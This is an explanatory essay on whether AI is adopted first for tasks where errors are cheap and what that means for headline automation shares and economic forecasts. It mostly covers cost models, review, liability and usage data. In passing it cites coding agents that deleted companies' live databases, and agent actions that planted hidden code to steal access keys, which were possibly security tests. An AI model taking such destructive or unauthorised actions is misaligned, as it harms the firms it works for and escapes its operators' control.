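# Does AI automate low-stakes tasks first, and what does that mean for forecasts of its impact?

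## What are low-stakes tasks, and what do automation shares count?

Economists and AI companies usually describe the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) at work as the share of tasks, jobs, conversations or lines of code that AI does or could do. Any such published figure is a headline automation share. Almost none of these figures account for how much harm a mistake would do. An AI system that drafts a thousand cold sales emails and one that works out a thousand drug doses have each done a thousand tasks, though few people would call the two achievements equal. The question is whether people mainly give AI work like the sales emails, where mistakes do little harm, and whether the headline shares therefore make AI's effects look bigger than they are.

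Which tasks AI automates first matters because forecasters use task shares in their models. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, treats every job in the US economy as a bundle of tasks that AI leaves alone, helps with, takes over or newly creates. Readers enter their own guesses about how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it, and get back a picture of the economy in 2030. Suppose AI does a fifth of all tasks today. If those tasks are representative of all work, a forecaster can reasonably scale up from them. If they are the tasks where mistakes do the least harm, the forecaster may already be overestimating AI's effect, and has learned little about when AI will take on the rest. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity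 growth after accounting for the tasks at which Claude fails, but that correction covers only how often Claude fails, not how much harm each failure does.

### Tasks, jobs and who does the work

The labour economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as performing a calculation or moving an object. A job is a bundle of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, shows in its review of automation predictions that estimates depend heavily on which unit is used. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which whole occupations machines could take over, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. Three years later Melanie Arntz and colleagues started from their scores for occupations, allowed for the tasks that workers reported doing, and estimated 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

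Most task counts use *Task Statements*, a list from the US government's Occupational Information Network (O*NET). Its current release has 18,838 entries, each belonging to one occupation. For example, casino cashiers "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons", and computer systems engineers "monitor system operation to detect potential problems". Unless a researcher adds weights, every entry counts as one task, whether it takes a minute a month or most of the week.

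Automation means that AI does the task, and augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classify conversations by how the user interacts with Claude. They count a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, either with little back-and-forth or with feedback as needed. They count it as augmentation if the user asks for explanations, works through successive drafts with Claude or wants comments on their own work. These labels don't depend on how important the task is. "Translate this paragraph into French" is automation whether the paragraph comes from a menu or from a consent form for surgery.

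### What makes a task low-stakes

The stakes of a task are the loss that follows if a person or a machine does it wrongly and nobody catches the error in time. Three things set them: how large the loss is, how likely someone is to notice the error, and whether anyone can undo it. Some simple arithmetic shows how they combine. Let L be the full loss from an error that nobody notices, c the chance that someone notices it, and r what the error still costs once they have. If they can undo it, r is small; if they can't, r is close to L. The average cost of one error is then

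(1 − c) × L + c × r

Suppose a software bug costs $10,000 if it reaches customers, automated tests catch 99 bugs in 100, and a fix takes $20 of a programmer's time. The average bug then costs about $120, compared with $10,000 without the tests. But a nurse who notices a wrong injection a minute later can often do little about it, so a high catch rate c barely reduces the harm.

A task is error-tolerant if this average is small, either because L is small, as with a rhyme for a birthday card, or because the checks are good, as with the bug. So the stakes depend on the workplace as well as on the task. An email to a customer has low stakes if a clerk will reread the draft, but much higher stakes if it goes out automatically to everyone on the mailing list.

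It is tempting to use some more visible quality of a task as a stand-in for its stakes. None of the obvious ones works:

- Difficulty fails because reading out a drug dose to a colleague is about as easy as work gets, and a slip can kill.
- Pay fails because the first draft of a program that will go through thorough tests is hard, well-paid work in which most errors cost a few minutes.
- Length fails because somebody can spend a week compiling background reading for a workshop, and a missed article will hardly matter.
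- Schooling fails because lifeguards need a short course rather than a degree, and nobody can undo a drowning.
- Routineness, in the sense of work that follows explicit rules, fails because counting the sponges at the end of an operation is exactly that.

These distinctions matter because the usage data include measures of most of the stand-ins for stakes but no measure of stakes themselves. Anthropic's researchers estimate how long a task would take a person working alone and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the request. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) also assigns each task a value, defined as the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. Mistakes in a low-wage task may still be very expensive.

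Existing ratings of stakes are for whole jobs rather than individual tasks. In the questionnaire for O*NET's *Work Context*, workers rate how serious a mistake they could make in their current job, "one you can't easily correct", and separately rate how automated the job is, how much accuracy matters and how repetitive the work is. The glossary in *Work Context* from ESDC, Canada's employment ministry, calls the same idea "consequence of error". Both wordings cover the size of the loss and the difficulty of undoing it, but not the chance that a colleague notices the mistake first. The larger problem is that a pharmacist gets a single score for dispensing opioids and reordering paper bags, so the ratings can't be used to weight each task on O*NET's list by its stakes.

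### What each headline share counts

Five kinds of figure turn up again and again in news coverage and forecasts, and each is a percentage of something different.

**Exposure scores** estimate whether AI could do a task or speed it up, even if nobody uses it for that. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used human raters and the language model GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks. It counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. About 15% of US tasks met this threshold with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% did with additional software built on top of it. When the same ratings are grouped by worker, around 80% of the workforce have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half.

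Eloundou and colleagues say that they do not separate helping workers from displacing them, and that they do not predict when firms will adopt the technology. They count quality as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a language model had helped. A system that makes rare but disastrous errors could pass that test on most days. Stakes enter the study mainly because human raters and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble rating tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the need for such oversight is hard to predict.

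**Coverage.** This is the share of a job's tasks that appear in records of AI use. Anthropic's best-known version, from the January report, is that 49% of jobs have seen Claude used for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in its earlier work. The denominator is jobs, and a task gets in merely by turning up often enough in the data. Because Anthropic pools all its samples to date, a task that users brought to Claude in early 2025 and then abandoned still counts. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gave the figure as the share of jobs that "can now use AI" in a quarter of their tasks, which turns a record of use into a statement about capability. (Confusingly, Eloundou and colleagues have a 49% of their own: the workers who could have half or more of their tasks exposed, on the human raters' most generous count.)

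In a separate Anthropic study of the labour market, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33%. Part of that gap comes from the method, which counts only work-related use and gives augmentation half the weight of automation. But some of it reflects a real difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. Raters in 2023 had marked "authorize drug refills" as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. This looks like a case of high stakes keeping AI out, but it is only one task, and Anthropic lists legal limits and missing software as possible obstacles, along with the need for a human to verify the result.

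Anthropic's researchers improve on plain coverage with "effective AI coverage", which weights each task by the time it takes up and by how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers score near the top, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, because one of the two takes up most of their day. Radiologists also move up because Claude often succeeds at interpreting diagnostic images and preparing the reports, though the researchers used Claude itself to judge success. The formula still leaves out the stakes of a task, such as the harm from a missed tumour, which matters a good deal for radiologists.

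Appel and colleagues studied traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. In August 2025, 77% of those transcripts showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, while conversations on the ordinary chat website split almost evenly between the two. These percentages are shares of transcripts, so a firm that runs a million invoices through Claude counts a million times. They leave out work that nobody brings to Claude.

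The 77% may not reflect a good deal of back-and-forth, because each record is a single request and its answer, sometimes cut from the middle of a longer exchange. It also counts tasks handed over to Claude whether or not Claude completed them. In the November 2025 sample, about three-quarters of this business traffic was automation, but Claude succeeded at only 49% of the tasks by Anthropic's own measure. The 77% is also out of date, since Anthropic reports that the automated share of the business traffic had "decreased sharply" by February 2026.

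**Success on paid projects.** The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of these projects on which the result is at least as good as a professional's. This is closer than the other shares to what a client would want to know, because the agent has to deliver the whole project. But a botched logo and a botched building plan each count as one failure, and the index cannot include work that no one would give to a freelancer.

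**The share of code written by AI** is usually a percentage of lines of code, or of accepted changes to it. A line in a throwaway script counts as much as a line in a payment system, and the percentage doesn't show who reviewed either of them. Volume is also a poor guide because people may not have time to read all the code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and the company was producing more code per person. But reading everything their agents produced would take even the non-technical staff half of their working week. In the terms used above, c falls as output grows, unless the firm pays for some other kind of check. The same code could carry higher stakes in a company where AI writes most of it, because fewer people have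 read it.

### The argument in three premises

The claim that headline shares exaggerate AI's importance rests on a chain:

1. People and firms adopt AI first where errors are cheap.
2. The tasks where errors are cheap carry less value than the others.
3. Headline shares count those tasks at full weight, and so overstate AI's impact.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. The first would fail if adoption mostly followed something else, such as which work is already on a computer. Software would then lead because it is digital, and its tolerance of errors would be a coincidence. This is hard to rule out with data that don't measure stakes.

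The second premise, that low-stakes tasks add little value, may be the weakest, though most people would accept it. The harm from doing a task badly is separate from the benefit of doing it well, and one can be high while the other is low. A first draft of a program can contain errors and still be valuable if it will be tested. Checking the date on a form may add almost nothing on an ordinary day, even if a wrong date could cause harm.

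How well an automation share indicates AI's impact depends largely on whether "impact" means output, what happens to workers, or the strategic power of firms and states. A share that overstates AI's contribution to output might still be a fair guide to the prospects of data entry clerks. Shares can also be too low. Usage records from one company miss whatever people do with other companies' models, and in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that people put the share of their work AI could do on its own higher than the usage records for their occupations would suggest. Those users are heavier adopters than most workers, so their estimates are probably high. A share can give too much weight to low-stakes tasks and also miss a lot of AI use, in which case it is not obvious whether it is too high or too low.

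## Why would firms automate error-tolerant tasks first?

Firms have a simple reason to start where errors are cheap, as long as AI makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. Suppose a firm has some task to do many times over. A person costs w each time and gets it wrong with probability e_h. An AI system costs k and gets it wrong with probability e_a. Every error that nobody catches costs the firm L. If the firm adds the average loss from errors to each price, it will hand the task to AI, without any checking, when

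k + e_a × L < w + e_h × L

If AI is cheaper but errs more often, this gives a cut-off for the loss:

L* = (w − k) / (e_a − e_h)

L* is the money that AI saves on each task divided by the number of extra errors it makes per task. AI is cheaper than a person only when an uncaught error costs less than L*.

Suppose a person costs $50 per task and errs 2% of the time, while AI costs $1 and errs 5% of the time. AI saves $49 per task but makes three extra errors in every hundred tasks, so it is cheaper overall only when an error costs less than 49 / 0.03, or about $1,633. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does the same calculation in minutes. If a tool cuts 18 minutes from each task but adds three uncaught defects to every hundred, it is worth using only when fixing a defect later takes less than 600 minutes. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a framework that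 plots how predictable a task is against the cost per mistake, and uses this to separate tasks that suit automation from those that need human oversight. Spam filters have long been in the first group and self-driving cars in the second.

The cut-off depends on the labour saved as well as on the errors. With the same error rates, a task that costs $5 in labour has a cut-off of about $133, and one that costs $500 has a cut-off of about $16,600. So a firm that follows this rule will automate a $500 task with a $10,000 downside before a $5 task with a $200 downside. "Low stakes first" therefore means low stakes relative to the wages saved, and the first tasks automated need not be the least valuable ones.

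### Adding a reviewer

The firm can also pay someone to check the AI's work. Let the check cost $15 and catch 40% of the AI's errors, and ignore the cost of repairing them. Checked AI then costs $16 plus 3% of L, since three in five of its errors still get through. These are the average costs per task at three sizes of loss:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Unchecked AI | AI with review | Person |
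|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $6 | $19 | $52 |
| $2,000 | $101 | $76 | $90 |
| $10,000 | $501 | $316 | $250 |

Unchecked AI is cheapest when an error costs less than $750, AI with review when it costs $750 to $3,400, and a person when it costs more. If a person redid every task in which the reviewer found an error, the boundaries would move only slightly, to roughly $800 and $3,200.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the general rule for when to check a field that AI has read off a document. Review pays only if the AI's chance of being right is less than 1, minus the error rate that remains after review, minus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. With the numbers above, 0.95 must be less than 0.97 − 15/L, so the loss must again exceed $750. A firm therefore shouldn't use one confidence threshold for every field. If the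 AI is 95% sure of both a bank account number and a memo line, only the account number may be worth reviewing.

### When AI errs less than the person

So far AI has had a higher error rate than the person. If its rate falls from 5% to 4%, the cut-off, which is the cost per error below which unchecked AI is cheaper, rises by about $800, to $2,450. A fall from 3% to 2% has a much larger effect. The cut-off is $4,900 at 3% and $49,000 at 2.1%, and it disappears at 2%, the person's own error rate, because unchecked AI is then cheaper whatever an error costs.

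Once AI errs less often than the person, the firm gains most by automating its highest-stakes tasks first. If AI errs 1% of the time and the person still errs 2% of the time, AI saves $49 + 0.01L on each task. That is $50 when an error costs $100, and $10,049 when an error costs $1 million. A $15 human review that catches 40% of the AI's errors would still pay for itself when an error costs more than $3,750, but the firm would have no reason to give the task itself back to the person. "Low stakes first" therefore describes a period in which AI errs more often than people do, and firms would have to measure error rates to know when that period ends for a particular task.

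The reversal also depends on an error costing the same whether a person or an AI makes it. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the risk-adjusted costs of people and AI, and they split the AI's risk into reliability, compliance and reputation. Compliance and reputation could make an AI's mistake more expensive than the same mistake by an employee, because customers and regulators might punish it more harshly. If the AI's mistake cost three times as much, an AI that errs 1% of the time would have an average loss of 0.03L, against 0.02L for the person, and the cut-off would return at $4,900 even though the AI makes half as many mistakes.

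### What it costs to check AI's work

Verification cost, the time and money needed to check an AI's output well enough to use it, could be both the most important number in the example and the one I made up with the least evidence.

A 40% catch rate may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. At a 30% catch rate, review is the best option only when an error costs between $1,000 and about $2,270, and at about 18% it is never the best option.

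Some errors are nearly impossible to catch by reading. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes fabricated citations from missed controlling precedents in AI-drafted legal work. A lawyer can look up a citation in a database, but can find a missed precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. Checking for omissions can therefore cost almost as much as the $50 the firm was trying to save.

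Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model a firm that uses AI for a task only if computing, review and correction together cost less per acceptable result than paying a person to do the task. If review and correction take 18 minutes at $50 an hour, using AI costs $15 even if computing is free. In this model, high stakes make AI more expensive by adding review time, since a firm will want more checking before it accepts a result that could do serious harm.

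Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up a defect than the one before. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that rate, if a worker knows how often the AI errs and checks for the ideal length of time, about 0.85% of the drafts that pass the check still contain a defect, however good the AI is. A better model makes the work faster, but customers see no fewer mistakes until the model is good enough that nobody needs to check it.

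Workers who trust AI too much can look more productive than they are. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes of measured time per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra defects. Lijo then tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

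Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first uses of AI to catch on because people can check them in seconds. If they are right, early adoption is a better sign of how easy the work was to check than of how much harm an error could do.

### Why firms may automate only part of a task

The example treats the AI's price and error rate as fixed, but a firm can often pay for a more accurate system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing. The labour that AI saves grows much more steadily. So a firm keeps buying accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, which often happens before the AI can do the whole task. In radiology, for example,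 the AI might shorten a long list of possible findings and leave the final choice to the radiologist.

Li and colleagues applied this to 420 tasks that involve vision, across 263 occupations, and surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate the work has to be. They found that firms building their own systems would gain by automating about 11% of the visual work in these tasks, measured by pay, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread the cost of a system over the whole economy.

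Their estimates can't show the reversal because they leave out any gain from AI that performs better than people. They justify the omission by arguing that a system as good as a person will be worth building before a better, more expensive one. That seems reasonable for a system a firm trains for itself. It is less convincing for a general model that millions of customers rent, since the developer has already paid for the accuracy.

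Firms have less reason to split a task between AI and people if the cost of accuracy does not rise. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, the worker with the lowest risk-adjusted cost, whether human or AI, does the whole task unless there is a tie or a rule that people must do some minimum share. But a firm can also have people review only some of the AI's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what share of an AI agent's actions should go ahead without review when errors spread through unreviewed actions. The best share is 78% when the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, 8% when it is four-fifths, and zero when the harm exceeds the cost of review. These figures come from a conceptual model rather than from data, but they show how quickly autonomy can disappear as stakes rise.

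### When the reviewers are busy

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, find that an automated system should pass a case to a human expert when the expected loss from leaving it to AI is greater than the expert's fee plus the cost of delaying other cases. The threshold for human review therefore rises with the backlog, so a case that an expert would review when the queue is short may go unreviewed when it is long.

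Error rates can also drift, for instance because fraudsters change their methods. Wang and Rachev show that the bar for human review should then fall, provided the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. But if the cases that need human review arrive faster than the experts can clear them, no rule can keep both the queue and the errors under control, and the firm has to hire more experts or turn work away.

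One simulation modeled a content moderation team that received ten cases a minute and could review at most 7.5. With the best fixed threshold for review, the average cost was 58 in the simulation's units. A rule that responded to the backlog lowered it to 27. Also responding to drift lowered it only to 26, but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. The simulation assumes that the experts never make mistakes, so it probably overstates how well human review works.

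In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model the errors that escape review and come back as repair work. In their formula, the average wait depends on the square of the time each job takes, so a few very long jobs can increase it a lot. Suppose jobs arrive at random, each takes a person exactly an hour, and the team is busy 80% of the time. A new job then waits two hours on average. Now suppose AI drafts everything, each draft takes 20 minutes to review, and one in 20 comes back for ten hours of repairs. The average job takes only 50 minutes of human time, but the average wait grows to about six and a half hours.

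The same AI would have helped this team if it had been busy 98% of the time. It would have cut the average wait from about 24 hours to under 15, because saving time shortens waits more when people are close to overload. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that busy reviewers rationally check less, so a task that was error-tolerant when the firm first automated it may no longer be as the queue grows.

### Rare disasters and who pays for them

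The cut-off treats all losses with the same average alike. A coin flip that costs $20 half the time and a one in 100,000 chance of losing a million dollars both cost $10 on average, but few managers would be equally willing to accept them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, cite coding agents that deleted companies' live databases in 2025 and 2026. In their model, automation is worthwhile only if its value exceeds the expected loss, the cost of controls and administration, and an extra charge for the worst outcomes. The charge is based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $20 for the coin flip and $200 for the rare disaster. If the firm adds a tenth of that to the expected loss, the coin flip costs $12 and the disaster $30.

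Insurance could replace the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular premium, but firms can't count on it yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither mention nor price it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. They also note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at many firms at once. The exclusions are real, though several contributors work for insurers and would benefit from a larger market.

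Without insurance, somebody else has to bear the loss. Xu and colleagues observe that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for damage from failures, which leaves the loss with their customers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should hold people who use AI agents liable for the harm those agents cause, much as it does employers and others who act through human agents. The economic reason is that whoever pays for the harm has an incentive to prevent it. But the law isn't settled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company tells investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the user or the firm that deployed it.

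Liability affects the cut-off because a firm weighs only the losses it expects to pay. In the original example, the cut-off is $1,633 for a firm that bears the full loss and about $6,500 for one that can leave three-quarters of every loss with customers or the public. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become a serious problem as AI takes on longer tasks, because firms that deploy unverified AI keep the gains and pass on much of the risk.

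Employees may bring AI into high-stakes work earlier than their firm would choose, because they may lose less from a failure than the firm does. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who is responsible for a task and can do it by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. A worker who would save $49 worth of effort and bear a tenth of the loss would use unchecked AI until an error cost about $16,300, ten times the employer's cut-off. Huang and colleagues also find that a worker who is only slightly worse than a colleague at spotting errors may stop checking altogether.

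### Do firms really weigh expected losses?

Some people judge automation by its worst case rather than its average performance. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that the benefits of AI agents build up gradually while failures are sudden and hard to reverse, and that one memorable failure can put people off far more than its probability warrants. In their view, better average reliability won't increase adoption while a catastrophe remains plausible. If they are right, firms might keep giving high-stakes work to people long after AI makes fewer errors, or indefinitely. They cite research on loss aversion but do not test the claim on firms.

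A strict worst-case rule favours people over AI only if the AI's worst case is worse, since a tired employee can also delete a database. The AI's worst case may well be worse for an agent that can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, but this is less obvious for one that drafts a single letter.

Surveys don't show whether firms weigh expected losses or worry about the worst case. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. A firm that worries about the worst case would do that, but so would a firm that weighs expected losses if AI erred too often.

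Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work randomly described as either standardised or complex, requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, and put slightly more weight on human oversight. But the descriptions differed in complexity, and neither specified how much harm an error would do. Managers could be less willing to use AI for complex work because AI fails at it more often, because it is harder to check, or because mistakes in it do more harm.

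Even a firm that wants to weigh expected losses needs to know the AI's error rate. Lijo calculates how many drafts a firm must check without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below a given level. Showing that the AI errs less often than the person in the example, who errs 2% of the time, takes 149 error-free drafts in a row. An AI with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 22% chance of passing that test. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000, which a firm might reasonably want where an error could kill someone, takes about 3,000 error-free drafts, each checked thoroughly. A firm could therefore keep using its staff for a dangerous task even if its AI is better at it, because it has never checked enough of the AI's work to find out.

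## Is AI actually used mostly where mistakes are cheap?

If firms weigh the wages they save against the harm from extra errors, we should see AI used often where an uncaught error does little harm and rarely where it does a lot. The usage data roughly fit this. Most of what AI agents do carries little risk, and few people who prescribe treatments use AI to do it. But the data would look much the same if people used AI for whatever work was already on a computer, and the few studies that rate risk directly can't rule out this explanation.

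### How risky are the things AI agents do?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring stakes directly. It studies AI agents, which are models that can act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 of these actions from its API in late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that no harm would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm.

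The vast majority of the actions were low-risk. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of all the actions. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The riskiest groups of similar actions included planting hidden code to steal access keys (an average risk of 6.0), moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests rather than real work.

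Counting individual actions gives coding too much weight. A coding agent may open, edit and test files hundreds of times to fix one bug, while an agent that refunds a customer may need only a few steps. If a coding task takes 200 actions and any other task takes 20, coding can account for half of all actions but only about 9% of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many steps. The extra weight on coding probably also makes agents look safer than they are, since a programmer can usually undo an edit to a file.

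The 0.8% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Most of what people do at work is reversible, even in high-stakes jobs. An accountant may open hundreds of files and correct dozens of formulas before filing one tax return. If an agent took 125 actions on every project and only the last was irreversible, just 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible, but every project would have an irreversible result. To show that people keep agents away from irreversible work, Anthropic would need to know how often people take irreversible steps when they do the same work themselves.

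The 73% is an upper bound on direct involvement, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But Anthropic can't see whether people check the work after it leaves its systems. People took part in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work isn't always high-stakes, but the gap may mean that people stop supervising agents when supervision becomes impractical, rather than when mistakes would do little harm.

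Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that the agents firms put into production tend to be simple and supervised by people. This is roughly what the cut-off rule predicts, but a cautious firm would do the same with any new technology, whatever the stakes.

### Do people avoid the riskier tasks?

To find out whether risk deters people from using AI, researchers have to compare the tasks people bring to it with the ones they don't. Chawla, Singh and colleagues did this for computer jobs in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*. They took 609 tasks from O*NET's list, covering 27 occupations from web developers to penetration testers (people who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses). Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated each task from 0 to 5 for risk and for reward, meaning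 the time or money an expert would save by using AI after accounting for the effort of checking its work. They averaged the models' ratings and called a task high-risk if its average risk rating was 4 or more and low-risk if it was 2 or less.

Chawla and colleagues then looked up their ratings for the ten computer tasks that came up most often in Anthropic's usage data, which accounted for most of the conversations about computer tasks. Eight were high-reward and medium-risk, one was high-reward and low-risk, and one was medium on both. They call the combination of high reward and medium risk the "sweet spot" for AI, and take its match with actual usage as support for their ratings.

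A task rated medium risk can still have high stakes. One of the ten tasks is resolving hardware, software and network problems, and an administrator who gets that wrong can take a whole company offline. The models also based their ratings on how much more harm was likely if an expert used AI than if the expert worked alone, so a dangerous task should get a low score if AI makes it no more dangerous.

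The top ten tasks are weak evidence that risk deters people from using AI. Of the 609 tasks, 461 are medium-risk, so ten picked at random would include, on average, 1.2 low-risk, 7.6 medium-risk and 1.2 high-risk tasks. The actual top ten has one low-risk task, nine medium-risk tasks and no high-risk ones, and a random ten would contain no high-risk task about 27% of the time. The top ten is good evidence, however, that people use AI where it saves a lot of work. Nine of the ten are high-reward, compared with fewer than half of the full list, and a random draw would produce that less than 1% of the time.

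Chawla and colleagues also report that high-risk tasks barely appear in the usage data as a whole. This could be better evidence that people avoid risk, but people who cared only about saving time would also mostly skip these tasks, because only one of the 74 is high-reward, compared with about half of the others. A fairer test would compare how often people use Claude for the 70 high-risk, medium-reward tasks and for the 224 tasks that are medium on both.

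The ratings are fairly uncertain. The average risk score ranged from 2.2 for one model to 3.6 for another, a wide gap given that the whole "medium" band runs from 2 to 4. Six human experts agreed with about 93% of the risk scores they reviewed, but they saw the scores and the models' reasons before deciding whether they agreed. A more independent check used an existing survey of workers that covered 144 of the tasks. The models tended to rate AI's net benefit lower for tasks that workers said took more expertise or involved more uncertainty, which is at least the expected direction.

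Usage records have another problem, which better ratings wouldn't solve. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that a program sorting conversations into tasks normally can't see the user's job. A lawyer editing a contract and an assistant editing a newsletter may both get the label "edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of conversations in OpenAI's data got that label, although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations whose O*NET list includes the task. Not knowing the user's job is especially a problem for studying stakes, because the harm an editing mistake can do depends almost entirely on what the document is for.

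Bick and colleagues instead surveyed nearly 14,000 employed Americans aged 18 to 64, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and then ticked those for which they regularly used generative AI. In May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The researchers call this use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used AI, but no more than 70% of the people doing any given task used AI for it.

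They also used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores to predict how many workers would use AI for each task. Some of the largest gaps between prediction and reality were these:

| Task | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe medical treatments or devices | 25.5% | 4.9% |
| Evaluate patients' conditions or treatments | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| Check documents for accuracy or compliance | 27.6% | 7.9% |
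| Operate office equipment | 18.4% | 4.1% |
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 27.8% | 50.1% |
| Test sites or materials for environmental hazards | 8.9% | 37.9% |

Workers use AI less than predicted for the tasks in the medical rows, which looks like caution about stakes. But they also use it much less than predicted to operate office equipment, where mistakes are unlikely to hurt anyone. And people use AI for legal research nearly twice as often as its exposure score predicts, even though a missed precedent can lose a case.

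The pattern is just as mixed across whole occupations. Among information security analysts, 85% use AI at work, the second-highest rate of any occupation, even though Chawla and colleagues rated the job as having more risk than reward. Only 8% of receptionists use it, compared with a predicted 54%, although most of a receptionist's mistakes do little harm. Stakes could still matter within a job, since a security analyst may use AI to write reports but not on the live network. But the stakes of a job are a poor guide to whether the people in it use AI.

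A more systematic test would be easy to run with published data. A researcher could combine Bick and colleagues' adoption rates for occupations and tasks with O*NET's "consequence of error" ratings, and check whether workers in jobs where errors are more serious use AI less than the exposure scores predict. The test would be crude, because those ratings are for whole jobs rather than individual tasks.

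### Estimates that assume risk matters

Chawla and colleagues extended their ratings to 108 occupations in health care and law, and found that risk outweighed reward in 99 of them. The nine exceptions were mostly support roles such as paralegals and medical transcriptionists. These ratings don't show whether risk holds back AI use, because they are six models' opinions about how AI would perform, not records of what doctors and lawyers do with it. The 99 also include jobs in which AI isn't especially risky but hardly helps. Hospital orderlies have a lower risk score than web developers (2.18 against 2.55), and are among the 99 only because their reward score is even lower, at 1.21.

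Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, build the effect of risk into a formula called the Tech-Risk Dual-Factor Model. They had four language models score 2,087 work activities for how well AI can do them, from 0 to 3, and for how much harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. A risk score of 4 means a failure could lead to serious litigation, and a 5 means it could cause injury or death. The formula turns the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1. An activity that AI can do completely gets 1 if its risk is 1 or 2, 0.7 at risk 3, 0.3 at risk 4 and 0 at risk 5. Each task gets the index of its least automatable activity, and each occupation gets the average index of its tasks, weighted by their importance.

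On this measure, only 4.4% of 923 occupations are highly exposed to automation, and just over half are well protected. Oral surgeons score zero, the score the formula gives any job in which every task includes a step that is potentially lethal or beyond current AI. Gao and Huang assumed that risk limits adoption, so their model can't show that it does. They call the caps heuristic and say that researchers still need to calibrate them against data on insurance and legal settlements.

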